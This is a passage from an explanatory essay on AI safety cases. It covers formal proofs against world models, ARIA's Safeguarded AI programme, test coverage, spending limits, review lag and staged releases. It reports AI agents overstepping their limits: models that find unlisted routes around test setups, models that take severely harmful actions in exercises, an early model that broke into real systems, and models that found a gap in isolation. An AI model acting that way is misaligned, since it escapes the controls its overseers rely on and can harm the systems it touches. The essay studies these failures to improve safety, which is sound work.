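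People are hard to predict, so the world model can allow each person a set of possible actions, and the proof must hold for all of them. At the depot, the model could let the driver start or stop the pump at any moment, and let the liquid have any density of at least 70% of the design value. A proof that the tank never overflows would cover every mistake the driver could make with the pump, including mistakes nobody has thought of. It would not cover the forgotten pipe, because the model contains no such pipe, so the tank could overflow even though the proof was correct.

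Dalrymple and colleagues would allow for this by including uncertainty about the world model itself. Suppose the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, given that it has been right so far. If a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps in the model, the probability that it is safe for n steps in reality is at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million, this is 99% for 10,000 steps but only 37% for a million. The formula is correct, but somebody has to supply ε. Because ε must allow for things like the missing pipe, choosing a value for it means making a claim about how complete the hazard list is.

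In reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the most worrying AI systems would be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if this is possible, sufficiently accurate world models should be possible too. This argument is weak because proving that a system is safe takes more complete knowledge than carrying out a plan. For example, a burglar can get into a house by knowing about one open window, but proving that the house is secure requires knowing about all of them.

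A better reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit, so engineers can check them while the system is running. A self-driving car, for example, could switch to a simpler backup system when the road no longer matches its model.

A correct proof leaves no gaps within the world model, but a capable AI system might find a difference between the model and the world. Attackers have already exploited such differences in some formally verified systems, using physical properties of the hardware.

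| Condition | Lack of ability | Isolation | Proof against a world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known quantity | Uncertain, because tests can underestimate ability | Yes, the contents of the sealed environment | Yes, the harm that the specification allows |
| Known boundary | Only if all serious harm needs the tested ability | The network, although people also carry results out | Only for routes in the world model |
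| Works whatever the cause | Yes, if the ability is really missing | Yes, while the seal holds | Only for causes the world model includes |
| Nothing searches for gaps | No, users look for better tools and instructions | No, OpenAI's models found a gap | No, but only gaps outside the world model matter |

### The proof programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI to make such proofs practical. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. One of its original aims was to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its safety.

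The programme has since dropped its plan to fund specialised AI for this work. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that it expected general models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the programme's revised plan, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme moved £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs, and its first applications are in cybersecurity.

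Software is a good place to start because engineers decide what goes into a program, so they can model it much more completely than they can model society. An earlier American project produced verified software that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Ammann hopes to extend the method to power grids, medical devices and scientific models. As AI takes over more of the proving, Ammann expects trust to depend more and more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully.

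### Open-ended uses and narrow ones

There are several reasons to think that no safety case can cover all of a general AI model's hazards. The most obvious is that people can use the model for almost anything, whereas the depot's tank has only one use.

Testers cannot try every situation. If 20 yes-or-no features describe a test, such as whether the task has a solution and whether the surroundings look real, there are more than a million possible combinations. But a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover every combination of any three features. There are 1,140 sets of three, with eight combinations each, or 9,120 in total. Anthropic's missing test combined only about three features, so this approach would have included it, but only if somebody had listed those features.

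One reply is to use AI for narrower jobs. A company might use an agent only to translate old programs into a newer programming language. It could then define a correct result as a new program that does the same thing as the old one. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, although someone would still have to list the pathogens.

An agent with a narrow job has a clear design intent, which makes relative completeness a realistic aim. The company still has to make sure nobody gives the agent other work. The safety case also covers only that job, and other people may use the same model for very different ones.

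### Agents that look for a way through

A second difficulty is that an AI agent can search for routes that its developers have not listed, and it doesn't need a harmful goal to do so. Anthropic found no evidence that its models were pursuing anything beyond the cybersecurity exercises. When the models couldn't reach the intended target, they looked for another way to finish the task. Such tests encourage this persistence, and because testers run them many thousands of times, a model may find even a rare route.

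Limits on permissions reduce the damage an agent can do by any route. Suppose each of 20 agents can spend £500 a day, the bank enforces the limit, and somebody checks the accounts every three days. The agents can waste at most £30,000 before a check, whatever the reason. That maximum meets the condition of being a known quantity, as the size of the depot's tank does.

Such a limit covers direct spending, but not the harm an agent could cause by persuading an employee to make a payment or by writing faulty code that other companies install. The limit also works only if it stays in place, and the kind of drift Carlucci and colleagues describe could raise it one exception at a time.

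An agent can also act faster than people review its work. In the published documents, people review flagged cases about 30 minutes after the agent has finished. If the agent starts another task right away and acts every ten seconds, it takes 180 actions before the review. Carlucci and colleagues propose slowing the agent down or holding back its output until the reviewers catch up. Either measure limits how much can happen before somebody notices a problem, but gives up some of the speed for which the company adopted the agent.

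### New models without a record

At the depot, engineers could use spills at similar depots to estimate how much their fault tree had missed. Carlucci and colleagues count no past cases of catastrophic loss of control of an AI system, so there is no comparable record.

The record of milder incidents may not apply to the next model. In the exercise that Anthropic built after the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 took a severely harmful action in 22% of runs, Opus 4.8 in 39%, and Mythos 5 in 82%, while two newer models did so in about a third. Anyone who had predicted Mythos 5's behaviour from the two Opus models would have expected less than half the measured rate.

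Developers can build a record for each new model by releasing it in stages and monitoring its use. Suppose 1,000 people each give the model ten tasks a day for 30 days, and none of these 300,000 tasks leads to a serious incident. The developer can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 100,000 tasks lead to one. If the model then handles 100 million tasks a day, there could be up to about 1,000 serious incidents a day at that rate. If use grows only tenfold in the next month, there could be up to about 30 in the month, and the developer could stop the release after the first.

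A staged release therefore gives evidence about how often visible harms occur at roughly the scale of use already reached. It offers little protection against a harm so severe that a single case would be unacceptable, or against a harm that appears only when very large numbers of people use the model.

The record can also be incomplete. In March 2026, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems during one of the misconfigured tests. METR's statement was still accurate, because the break-in did not happen in public use. But Anthropic did not find the incident until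 August, so it was missing from the record for seven months.
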